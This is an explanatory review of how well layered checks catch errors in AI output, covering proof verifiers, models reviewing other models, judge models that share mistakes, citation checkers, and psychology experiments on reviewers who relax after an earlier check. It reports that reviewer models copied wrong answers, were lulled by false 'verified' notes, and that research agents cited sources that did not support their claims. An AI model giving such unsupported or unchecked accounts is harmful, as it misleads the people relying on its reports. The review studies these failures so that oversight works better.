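Correct proofs of hard problems are rare, so Nie and colleagues first limited how many of them the verifier could reject, then measured how many wrong proofs it rejected. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are beyond the verifier's ability. On problems from the Putnam, a university maths competition, OSVerify rejected 70% of wrong proofs while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. The same model rejected 38% of wrong proofs when it judged each whole proof 16 times and the researchers counted the votes. On research-level problems, the figures were 58% and 36%. Extra training for the validator raised OSVerify's results to 90% on the Putnam problems and 62% on the research-level ones.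 Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they tested, so a user who has to set a threshold in advance will probably get somewhat worse results.

Even with a good verifier, most of the proofs that pass may be wrong. If one proof in ten is correct and the Putnam rates hold, an expert who reads every proof that passes will read 6.8 for each correct one under vote counting and 3.8 with OSVerify. OSVerify saves a lot of reading, but nearly three quarters of the proofs it passes would still be wrong, so an expert who took a pass as strong evidence would often be misled.

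Running on stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after the corrections. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed the mistake.

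Many products let the second model rewrite the answer, as Microsoft's Critique does. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) tested this with 12 open models in 48 pairs. Each model in a pair reviewed the other's answers to maths, knowledge, coding or reasoning questions. When the stronger model reviewed, the final answers were better than the weaker model's in 42 of the 48 pairs, but better than those the stronger model gave alone in only one. When the weaker model reviewed, it made the answers significantly worse in 22 pairs and better in 8.

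Reviewers often followed the answers they were checking. One question asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 on its own, but as a reviewer it wrote down the correct limit for the primes, copied Llama's incomplete list and answered 10. When the first model got a question wrong that a stronger reviewer could solve alone, the reviewed answer was right only 40% of the time.

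A large c may therefore show only that a strong model corrected a weak one's errors. Using the strong model from the start would usually leave as few errors or fewer, without a "reviewed" label to reassure people. Zhang and Shrestha also had both models answer separately and used a selector to pick one answer. This was 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate than review, and cheaper. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may be harder to sway.

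### Verifiers that trust an earlier check

In a layered system, a later verifier often receives an earlier check's verdict along with the answer. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when that verdict is wrong. They gave language models C and C++ functions, some with a known security flaw and some with the flaw repaired. They also provided notes on each function from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. They falsified some of these notes, adding either a false assurance that the code checked a value before using it or a false alarm that such a check was missing. The models could have detected either kind of false note by reading the function.

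DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flaws when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. The drop was 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. A few models hardly changed, mostly ones that labeled nearly every function vulnerable whatever the notes said. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and sometimes raised it, because the model looked at the line in question and found the supposedly missing check. The DeepSeek model disputed notes with false alarms in 80% of its answers, but notes with false assurances in only 28%.

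The model did better when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, refuting 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The false assurances seem to have misled the model mainly by stopping it from checking.

An instruction to treat the assurances as unverified claims raised detection from 64% to 82% at first, but on new functions the gain shrank to 7 points, which could be due to chance. Verifying the notes in a separate step was more reliable. When the auditing model could see which notes had failed, its detection rate rose from 54% to 66% on a fresh set of functions. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

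These results concern models, and people may respond differently. They still matter for c, because a verifier that catches most errors on its own may catch fewer once an earlier layer has approved the work.

### Mistakes that models share

The overlap in errors that Hossain and colleagues found among judge models also appears on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli estimated that the nine verdicts carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and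 unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But the estimate was also about two when the models chose the better of two responses.

On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Shared errors can be hard to predict from the models' origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes two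 models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both missed.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how well a series of checks works when the checks tend to miss the same errors. The calculation assumes that half of all answers are wrong, and that each check on its own stops 70% of the wrong answers and rejects no right ones. It also assumes that some errors are harder to catch than others, so that any two checks' verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. The errors that survive the first check are then mostly the hard ones, and each further check stops a smaller share of the remaining errors. If the checks missed errors independently, each would stop 70% of them.

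| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those that pass, if misses are independent | The same, with correlated misses | Share of remaining errors that the last check stops, with correlated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 70% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% | 49% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 14% |

In Han's illustrative example, someone who measured one check's miss rate and multiplied it across five checks would expect only a twentieth of the errors that actually get through. Real stacks could do better or worse. If some errors fool every check, no number of checks will catch them all. Real verifiers also reject some correct answers, and Han shows that a long enough stack can discard correct answers faster than wrong ones.

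A second check adds more if it works differently from the first. *Theoria* (2026) compares a verifier that treats a solution as a series of rewriting steps with two model judges that assess the solution as a whole. At least one of the three made an error on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of them. Accepting only answers that both the step-by-step verifier and one of the judges approved gave a precision of 95–96%, about 4 to 5 points higher than any of the three alone. But the pair approved fewer than half of the answers.

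The evidence that switching to another company's model helps is weaker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by an outside model found 57%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer. Song also could not confirm that the records of the same-model reviews were unedited output.

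### Citation checks

A citation checker can test whether a reference is genuine or whether the source supports the claim. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on the first task, using 2,526 references, some genuine and some with invented or altered details. Most of the checkers were language models working from memory.

| Checker | False references caught | Genuine references flagged |
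|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |
| Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

Lookups increased false alarms because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database failed to return it. The last row is probably an upper limit, since Kim and colleagues developed the database program alongside the test.

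False alarms waste the most effort when errors are rare. If 10 references in 1,000 are false, Claude Opus 4.7 will flag about 9 of them along with 152 genuine ones, so a person who checks every flag will find one false reference for every 18 flags. Results vary widely between studies. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with web search judged 100 references, half of them invalid, and were right 38% of the time on average. The best model was right 56% of the time. It flagged every invalid reference, but also 88% of the valid ones.

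A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and then used a language model to compare the cited claims with their sources. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. When Onweller and colleagues let the models search longer, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline.

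These percentages may be too harsh, because the method applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counts uncertain cases as failures. A different benchmark, which *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises, measured citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Even at 94%, a report with 50 cited claims would have about three that its sources do not support.

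Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors to the step that introduced them. They studied three open research systems in which some models search and summarise, others write notes, and a coordinating model assembles the report. Models that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, but most of the others made many. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 71% of the sampled sentences in the research notes had some kind of mistake. The coordinating model introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports. About a third of its errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations, which can accompany a true statement.

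Adding citations removes no errors by itself, so its c is zero. If readers then check less carefully, more errors get through, unless the citations make errors so much easier to find that readers still catch at least as many as before.

### Tests and proof checkers

Studies of AI-written code often reveal little about how many errors a test suite misses, because they use the same tests to decide whether the code is correct. Zhang and Shrestha, for example, counted a program as correct if it passed its tests, so they would have counted a faulty program that passed as correct. The number of tests is also a poor guide to how many errors they catch. A sorting program that deletes repeated numbers will pass any number of tests if none of the test lists contains a repeat.

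Proof checkers catch far more errors. Unless the checker itself has a fault, it rejects every invalid proof of a formal statement, although it also rejects a sound argument with one step missing. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean long, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could carefully read that much, but the communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A sceptical mathematician then only has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions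 it relies on, with what Riemann conjectured.

That last task is harder when a model has written a new formal statement for every claim. Yin discusses Safe, a system that turns the steps of a model's reasoning into Lean theorems and proves them. Yin ranks the proofs second from the top on a six-level scale but puts the theorem statements at the bottom, because nothing outside the model confirms that they match the original reasoning. The defects that *Beyond LLM Judge* found show that such translations do go wrong.

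Any check that compares work with a standard can give the wrong result if the standard is wrong. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, graded AI models on financial paperwork using answer keys. One key recorded a client as meeting certain legal thresholds when the client's figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. The study's several layers of automated checks all missed the mistake. Ahuja found it only by looking into a result that seemed implausible.

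### How much is left for a person to read

Ahuja mainly wanted to measure how much of the output a person would still have to read. Four models did six kinds of document work, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling a balance, in three configurations. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also cited a passage and stated its confidence for each item. The third added a self-check against the source document.

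Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would start with the lowest-confidence items and stop at a set confidence level. Ahuja chose that level using half of the cases, aiming to keep the remaining errors to 1% of items, and tested it on the other half.

| | Plain | Citations and confidence | Citations, confidence and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Share a person must read | 100% | 49% | 44% |
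| Set-ups that stayed within the error limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average running time | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |

The second configuration exceeded the error limit in three set-ups and the self-check in four, so the figures do not support Ahuja's claim that only the self-check fails to hold the limit. The plain tool stayed within it because a person would read everything. It is safer to conclude that the self-check nearly doubled the running time without measurably improving accuracy. Stated confidence was also a weak guide to where the errors were. Given one right item and one wrong one, the models in the second configuration were more confident about the right one roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

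No one actually reviewed the output, so the calculation in effect assumes that a person catches every error they read. If the person caught only 60% of them, about 15 of the plain tool's 38 errors per 1,000 items would escape. With citations and confidence, the tool makes 52 errors. If 10 of those are in the part the person doesn't read, the person would miss about 17 of the other 42, and 27 would escape in total. To let only 15 escape, the person would have to catch 88% of the errors they read. Having half as much to read might make that possible, or the tool's stated confidence might make the person less careful with what they do read. Tests of a check on its own cannot show which will happen, because that depends on how people behave once the check exists.

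## Laboratory inspection tasks with a second checker

Psychologists have studied how people inspect something that has already been checked by giving them images with known defects. The researchers count how many defects each person catches. The images stay blurred until the person uncovers them with the mouse, so the researchers can also record how much of each image the person looked at and for how long. Much of this work comes from one group at the Technical University of Berlin, which has also run experiments with a simulated chemical plant.

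### After a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others had watched an industrial robot arm photograph boards, and believed they were double-checking its work, which appeared as red marks on their images. The researchers had placed the marks themselves. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session and 19 of the 24 in the last quarter (94.8% overall), leaving five for these students to find.

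Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects (85%), compared with 3.3 (66%) for students working after the robot. Both groups uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of each board on average and spent about the same time per image, roughly 19 seconds at the start and 11 by the end. Both also rated their effort as high.

The evidence for this drop is not very strong. It comes from five defects and about twenty people per group, and the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which can only detect worse performance in the robot group. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

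If the drop is real, the measures of time and coverage didn't detect it. A student can keep uncovering parts of a board by hand while thinking about something else. Cymek and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. They mention an earlier experiment in which people using an automated assistant opened the information that revealed an error, but missed the error and had no idea what the information had been. Eye tracking also suggests that people can look at something and miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), a review of research on medical images, describes three kinds of miss, which researchers traditionally think are about equally common. The person never looks at the target, looks at it for less than about half a second, or looks at it for longer and still doesn't report it. If circuit boards are similar, a measure of area covered would reveal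 only about a third of the misses.

The statistical comparison of time and area also left out the last quarter of the session, the only part with unmarked defects to find.

Far fewer defects escaped when people worked after the robot, even though they were less attentive. People working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects over the whole session. People working after the robot missed 1.7 of the five defects it had left, and no others, provided they kept its correct marks. By the break-even formula, a fall in the detection rate from 85% to 66% does net harm only if the check removes less than about 55% of the errors, and the robot removed 95%. A check that removed only 40% would do net harm if people relaxed as much as they did here, but they might relax less if they had often seen the check fail.

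Cymek and colleagues discuss the result as possible social loafing, but their experiment can't separate loafing from a response to how rare unmarked defects were. By the last quarter, the students working alone had seen 72 defects. The students working after the robot had seen 240 images with no unmarked defects, so they had good reason to expect none, whether or not they felt part of a team. There is little other evidence that people loaf because their partner is a robot. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags with cotton balls alone and with a human or robot partner, and performed equally well in all conditions.

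### After another person

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, ran two experiments in which two people supposedly searched the same images one after the other. The images imitated mammograms, and the target was a letter E hidden in visual noise, with the letter F as a decoy. Of the 320 images, 32 contained a target. A coloured frame warned people who took more than about nine seconds on an image, but they could keep searching.

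In the first experiment, neither partner saw the other's marks (blinded review). In the second experiment, the second inspector saw red squares around targets that the first had supposedly found. Cymek had scripted the squares to mark every target in the first three quarters of the session and none of the nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
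|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinded** | | | | |
| Image area searched | 89% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| Targets found, out of 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| **Second inspector sees marks** | | | | |
| Image area searched | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

Cymek found no sign of loafing in either position when review was blinded. The pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two independent people who each found 40% would together find about 64%. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

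When second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they searched each image for 7.0 seconds, significantly less than the first inspectors' 8.9 seconds. Much of that difference came from the first inspectors taking longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew a partner would see their marks. The second inspectors were 8% faster than people working alone and found almost as many targets, and neither difference was statistically significant. The pairs still found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, compared with 36% for one person.

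The pairs did about equally well in both experiments because the first inspectors' extra time made up for the second inspectors' haste. An automated check doesn't compensate in this way, since software doesn't search more thoroughly when someone will see its marks.

The pair scores in the second experiment are also partly hypothetical. They combine the finds of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who saw scripted marks instead of the first inspectors' own. The real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, so partners who saw their marks might have noticed the missed targets and searched harder.

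The clearest change was in false alarms. Second inspectors who saw their partner's marks averaged 0.4 over the session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. They apparently became reluctant to mark anything their partner had not. They may also have known they were doing less. When asked whether they had put in as much effort as they would have alone, they averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.1 for first inspectors, but this difference just missed statistical significance.

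Loafing was much more pronounced in a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. According to Cymek, second inspectors who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner checked far less and caught fewer deficient batches than people working alone. They did not put the effort they saved into the parallel task for which they alone were responsible. Second inspectors who could not see their partner's verdicts did not reduce their effort. Pairs still caught more deficient batches than single inspectors, whether or not the second inspector saw the first's verdicts.

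Workload is one likely reason for the difference between the two sets of experiments. Cymek and Manzey's participants had other tasks competing for their attention, the condition under which Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency. The alerts also differed. In the chemical task, an alert indicated only that something was wrong with a batch, so participants had to open all the measurements to verify it, whereas the image inspectors saw a red square marking where to look.

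The reliability of the first checker also matters. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) studied a routine error-checking task, which Cymek describes as checking a document. The second person spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reviewer, but not after a less reliable one. In Bertović's experiment on ultrasonic images of copper, the first inspector found only 66% of the flaws. Telling second inspectors that this colleague was highly experienced did not lower their detection rate, presumably because they could see what the colleague had missed.

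This is mildly reassuring about mediocre checks, which do the most harm if people trust them too much. But it only holds if people notice the checks' mistakes. An analyst who rarely opens the sources will rarely discover that an automated check has passed a false claim, and so may keep trusting the check more than it deserves.

### Two people watching one machine

The Berlin group also studied pairs of people who monitored an automated system at the same time. The nearest equivalent in AI review is two colleagues who each receive the same AI report and know that the other will read it too.

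Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people three tasks in a simulated chemical plant. In one task, the automation diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber, and checking a diagnosis meant opening two readings within a few seconds. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while members of a pair averaged 85 each. Together, the two covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone.

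If both members of a pair had checked as much as people did alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, together they would have covered about 137. The second person could therefore have added 25 checked diagnoses, but added only 13. The pairs were clearly ahead in the first two of twelve blocks, but their lead almost disappeared in nine of the other ten. People working alone checked more as they got used to the task, while members of pairs checked slightly less.

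The automation made no errors in that experiment, so the experiment could not show whether less checking meant more missed failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added failures to a similar task. Members of pairs who expected only a joint evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. Members of pairs who expected individual feedback checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, so two of them together did better than one person. The feedback was due only after the task, so expecting it was enough to change their behaviour. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found with 46 people that members of pairs checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure, and that expecting individual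 feedback reduced the effect.

These results support social loafing as an explanation more directly than the robot experiment does. All groups watched the same automation with the same performance record, so neither the rarity of errors nor trust in the machine can explain why members of pairs checked less. The results also suggest that making each person's checking visible could be a remedy.

Outside this group, human double checks have a poor record. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, some of which involved proofreading. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Cymek's image experiments later found a clear advantage for pairs. One difference is that the image experiments left more room for improvement.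 A person searching alone for the letter E found only about 40% of the targets, whereas a person working alone in the chemical plant already checked 78% of the diagnoses.

### When errors become rare

An automated check also makes errors rarer, which can lead people to miss a larger share of them. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

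Wolfe attributes a large part of this effect to a shift in how much evidence people demand before they report a target. If nearly every image is empty, an ambiguous shape is probably nothing, so people dismiss more ambiguous shapes, which leads to more misses and fewer false alarms. The opposite happens when targets are very common. People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff offered the less worrying explanation that people get used to pressing the "absent" key and sometimes press it by mistake. That may account for some misses in quick laboratory tasks, but it is a less natural explanation for radiologists' errors.

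Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, 12% in the session. Some of the gap may be because the radiologists knew the session was an experiment.

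People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In a study of a mobile game about airport security, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer might similarly keep finding misspelt names but miss the one citation in a thousand that refers to an invented paper.

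Suppose 10% of AI reports contain an error and a check removes nine errors out of ten. The reviewer then sees an error in about one report in a hundred. If the reviewer behaves like the people in the 2005 experiment, the miss rate nearly doubles, but far fewer errors get past the reviewer because the check has left so few.

| Items with an error | Errors missed | Items with a missed error |
|---|---|---|
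| 50% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

These people relaxed much less than the reviewer in Lijo's model, whose escape rate stays constant as drafts improve. They missed 16% of the targets when the error rate fell from 50% to 10%, but they would have had to miss 35% to keep the escape rate constant.

On these figures, the rarity of the remaining errors makes a check less useful than it looks but doesn't cancel its benefit. The effect is strongest for checks that remove most errors, where it can do the least damage. A check that removes 90% of errors makes the rest much rarer, but the reviewer could become much less careful before the benefit was lost. A check that removes 20% has a smaller benefit to lose, but it only lowers the error rate from 10% to 8%, which a reviewer would hardly notice. With a weak check, false reassurance is a greater danger than rarity.

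Reviewers tend to miss rare errors, and this effect is hard to counteract, which is a problem for anyone relying on them to catch the last few. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that drivers also overlook rare hazards, and that most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

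### Errors that the computer leaves unmarked

Radiologists have for years used software that marks suspicious areas on an image. When the software misses a cancer, its marks may draw attention elsewhere, or the absence of a mark may suggest that there is nothing to find. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) summarises earlier laboratory studies, including one by Kunar and colleagues and an eye-tracking study by Drew, Guthrie and Reback. In these studies, people missed fewer cancers with the software than without it when it marked the cancer correctly, but more when it left the cancer unmarked or marked the wrong place.

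People don't search an image systematically, which is part of the difficulty. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) point out in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked. Someone who has inspected two or three marked areas may therefore feel that they have covered more of the image than they have.

Patterson and Kunar tested whether the problem would disappear if the software showed a written message beside the image instead of drawing on it. In four experiments, 152 people recruited through a university each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software flagged an image. In the other two, every image had a message, and the message for unflagged images was "Cancer Absent"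 or "Cancer Not Likely".

People missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them, and the difference was larger when the software labeled every image. An explicit all-clear seems to have reassured people more than the absence of a label did. Total misses were lowest when the software labeled suspicious images "Cancer Present" and left the rest unlabeled. These results are directly relevant to AI products that put a "verified" label on everything they pass, although the labels in these experiments were wrong for a third of the cancers.

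Patterson and Kunar had no group working without software, so their experiments alone can't show that a missing flag made people perform worse than they would have unaided. They call the difference in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers over-reliance, but even an ideal reader would show some difference. In their images, 18% of flagged mammograms contained a cancer, compared with 5% of unflagged ones, so it made sense to demand more evidence before reporting a cancer in an unflagged image. The earlier comparisons with unaided readers are better evidence that the software itself caused misses.

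Warning people about the software's errors helps only partly. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning changed little. A stronger warning, with an instruction not to use the software's marks, reduced both misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong, but when cancers were rarer it reduced only false alarms. People still made more errors with wrong marks than with right ones. Timing may matter too, since *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports fewer misses when people searched the image before seeing any marks.

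The same thing happens with text. In an experiment with the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word 2003, 65 students at an American university edited a business letter, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The experimenters divided the students by admission test scores into those with stronger and weaker verbal skills.

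With the checker on, students corrected more of the errors it flagged, and the weaker students gained most. But both groups also spoiled correct passages by following its false alarms. With the checker off, the stronger students did much better than the weaker ones on the errors it missed. With it on, the stronger students left nearly twice as many of these errors in the letter as they had with it off, and did no better than the weaker students. This fits the prediction that a check is riskier when reviewers are careful.

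The experiment can't show whether the checker did more harm than good overall, because the experimenters chose equal numbers of each kind of error. But the break-even formula gives a rough answer for the stronger students. If a person's miss rate doubles, a check has to remove at least half of the errors to compensate. Word 2003 flagged only 6 of the 20 most common kinds of grammar error. If it removed 30% of the errors in a document, a careful writer whose miss rate doubled would leave 40% more errors than without the checker, even before counting the passages spoiled by false alarms. It probably caught a larger share of ordinary typing mistakes, so its overall effect on a letter could well be positive. Still, of the experiments so far, this one gives the most plausible case of a check making a skilled person's work worse.

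### From students and images to professionals and text

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers working for an hour or two, and few had anything at stake. This doesn't seem to matter much for the low-prevalence effect, since Wolfe cites the same pattern in radiologists, cervical smear specialists and newly trained airport screeners. The evidence about professionals is weaker for loafing and for unmarked errors. Patterson and Kunar argue that trained and untrained people search in similar ways, but they also cite a suggestion that experienced radiologists interact less with the software. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, notes that few studies have measured how such software changes the way readers search.

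Laboratory results could understate the problem. People who know that researchers are recording them tend to work harder, and they only have to do so for a short time. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Onnasch says that motivation drops much more over longer shifts of routine work with little monitoring or feedback. But a professional who signs a report has a reputation to protect, which might make them more careful, much as expecting feedback did for participants in the monitoring experiments.

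Reviewing an AI report also differs from inspecting circuit boards because the error may not be visible on the screen. A person who looks carefully will probably see a crack in a capacitor, but a wrong revenue figure looks like any other until the reader opens the company's accounts. In this respect, the simulated chemical plant is a better model, because people had to open readings to check the automation. When they loafed, they opened fewer readings. Counting the sources a reader opens may therefore reveal a loss of scrutiny that measuring time and area would miss, though it still wouldn't show whether the reader read them carefully or only glanced at them.

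Code falls somewhere in between. A reviewer can see the whole program, but some faults appear only when it runs on particular inputs. None of the laboratory tasks involved following an argument, either. Nothing about a scratched circuit board suggests that it is intact, whereas fluent prose and a citation may make a false claim in an AI report seem true.

The Berlin experiments on images also built trust in an unusual way, with a first checker that was perfect for three quarters of the session and then missed five or nine targets. Real automated checks miss errors from the first day. Some reviewers will catch a few of these early and stay alert, as participants did when they checked after an unreliable colleague, while others will catch none and conclude that the check is nearly perfect. An experiment closer to AI review would let the check fail occasionally from the start, without telling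 reviewers which errors they had missed.

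## Experiments on citations in AI answers

Citations don't remove errors by themselves, so their value depends on whether they help readers catch more of them. Sceptical readers can check a claim faster when a citation shows them where to look, but a citation can also give the impression that someone has already checked the claim.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI chatbots in the United States. One said that a link makes it seem "they actually went in and did research". Another took a high-confidence label to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". The same person would click on a source, but probably not when in a rush. Eight interviews are too few to estimate how many people reason like this.

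### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust even when they are useless. They had 303 people each type ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and the site added zero, one or five numbered citations, depending on the person's group. The site found these citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so ChatGPT had not used even the relevant ones to write it. For some participants, the site replaced these links with random ones from other people's questions. Participants could see a citation's web address by pointing the mouse at its number. After each answer, they rated their trust from 1 to 10.

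Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation seems to have produced nearly all of the extra trust.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, relevant citations raise trust by 0.394 points and random ones by 0.268 points less, a gain of 0.126. Judging by the spread of ratings and the group sizes, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten different people, which makes every result look more certain than it is. It is safer to conclude that random citations did not lower trust compared with no citations.

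*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment in the United States, also found that links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or invented.

Few people in the first experiment would have known that a citation was random, because they pointed at a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). Trust was lower for the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check answers they already doubt. Checking could also have lowered trust, since an irrelevant link is a good reason to trust an answer less. Trust in answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations. But people who had pointed at a random link didn't trust the next few answers any less, though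 they might have if the link had alarmed them.

People who saw five citations per answer trusted the answers about as much as people who saw one, but 58% of them checked at least one citation during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of this difference may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to cross one of five citation numbers than a single one.

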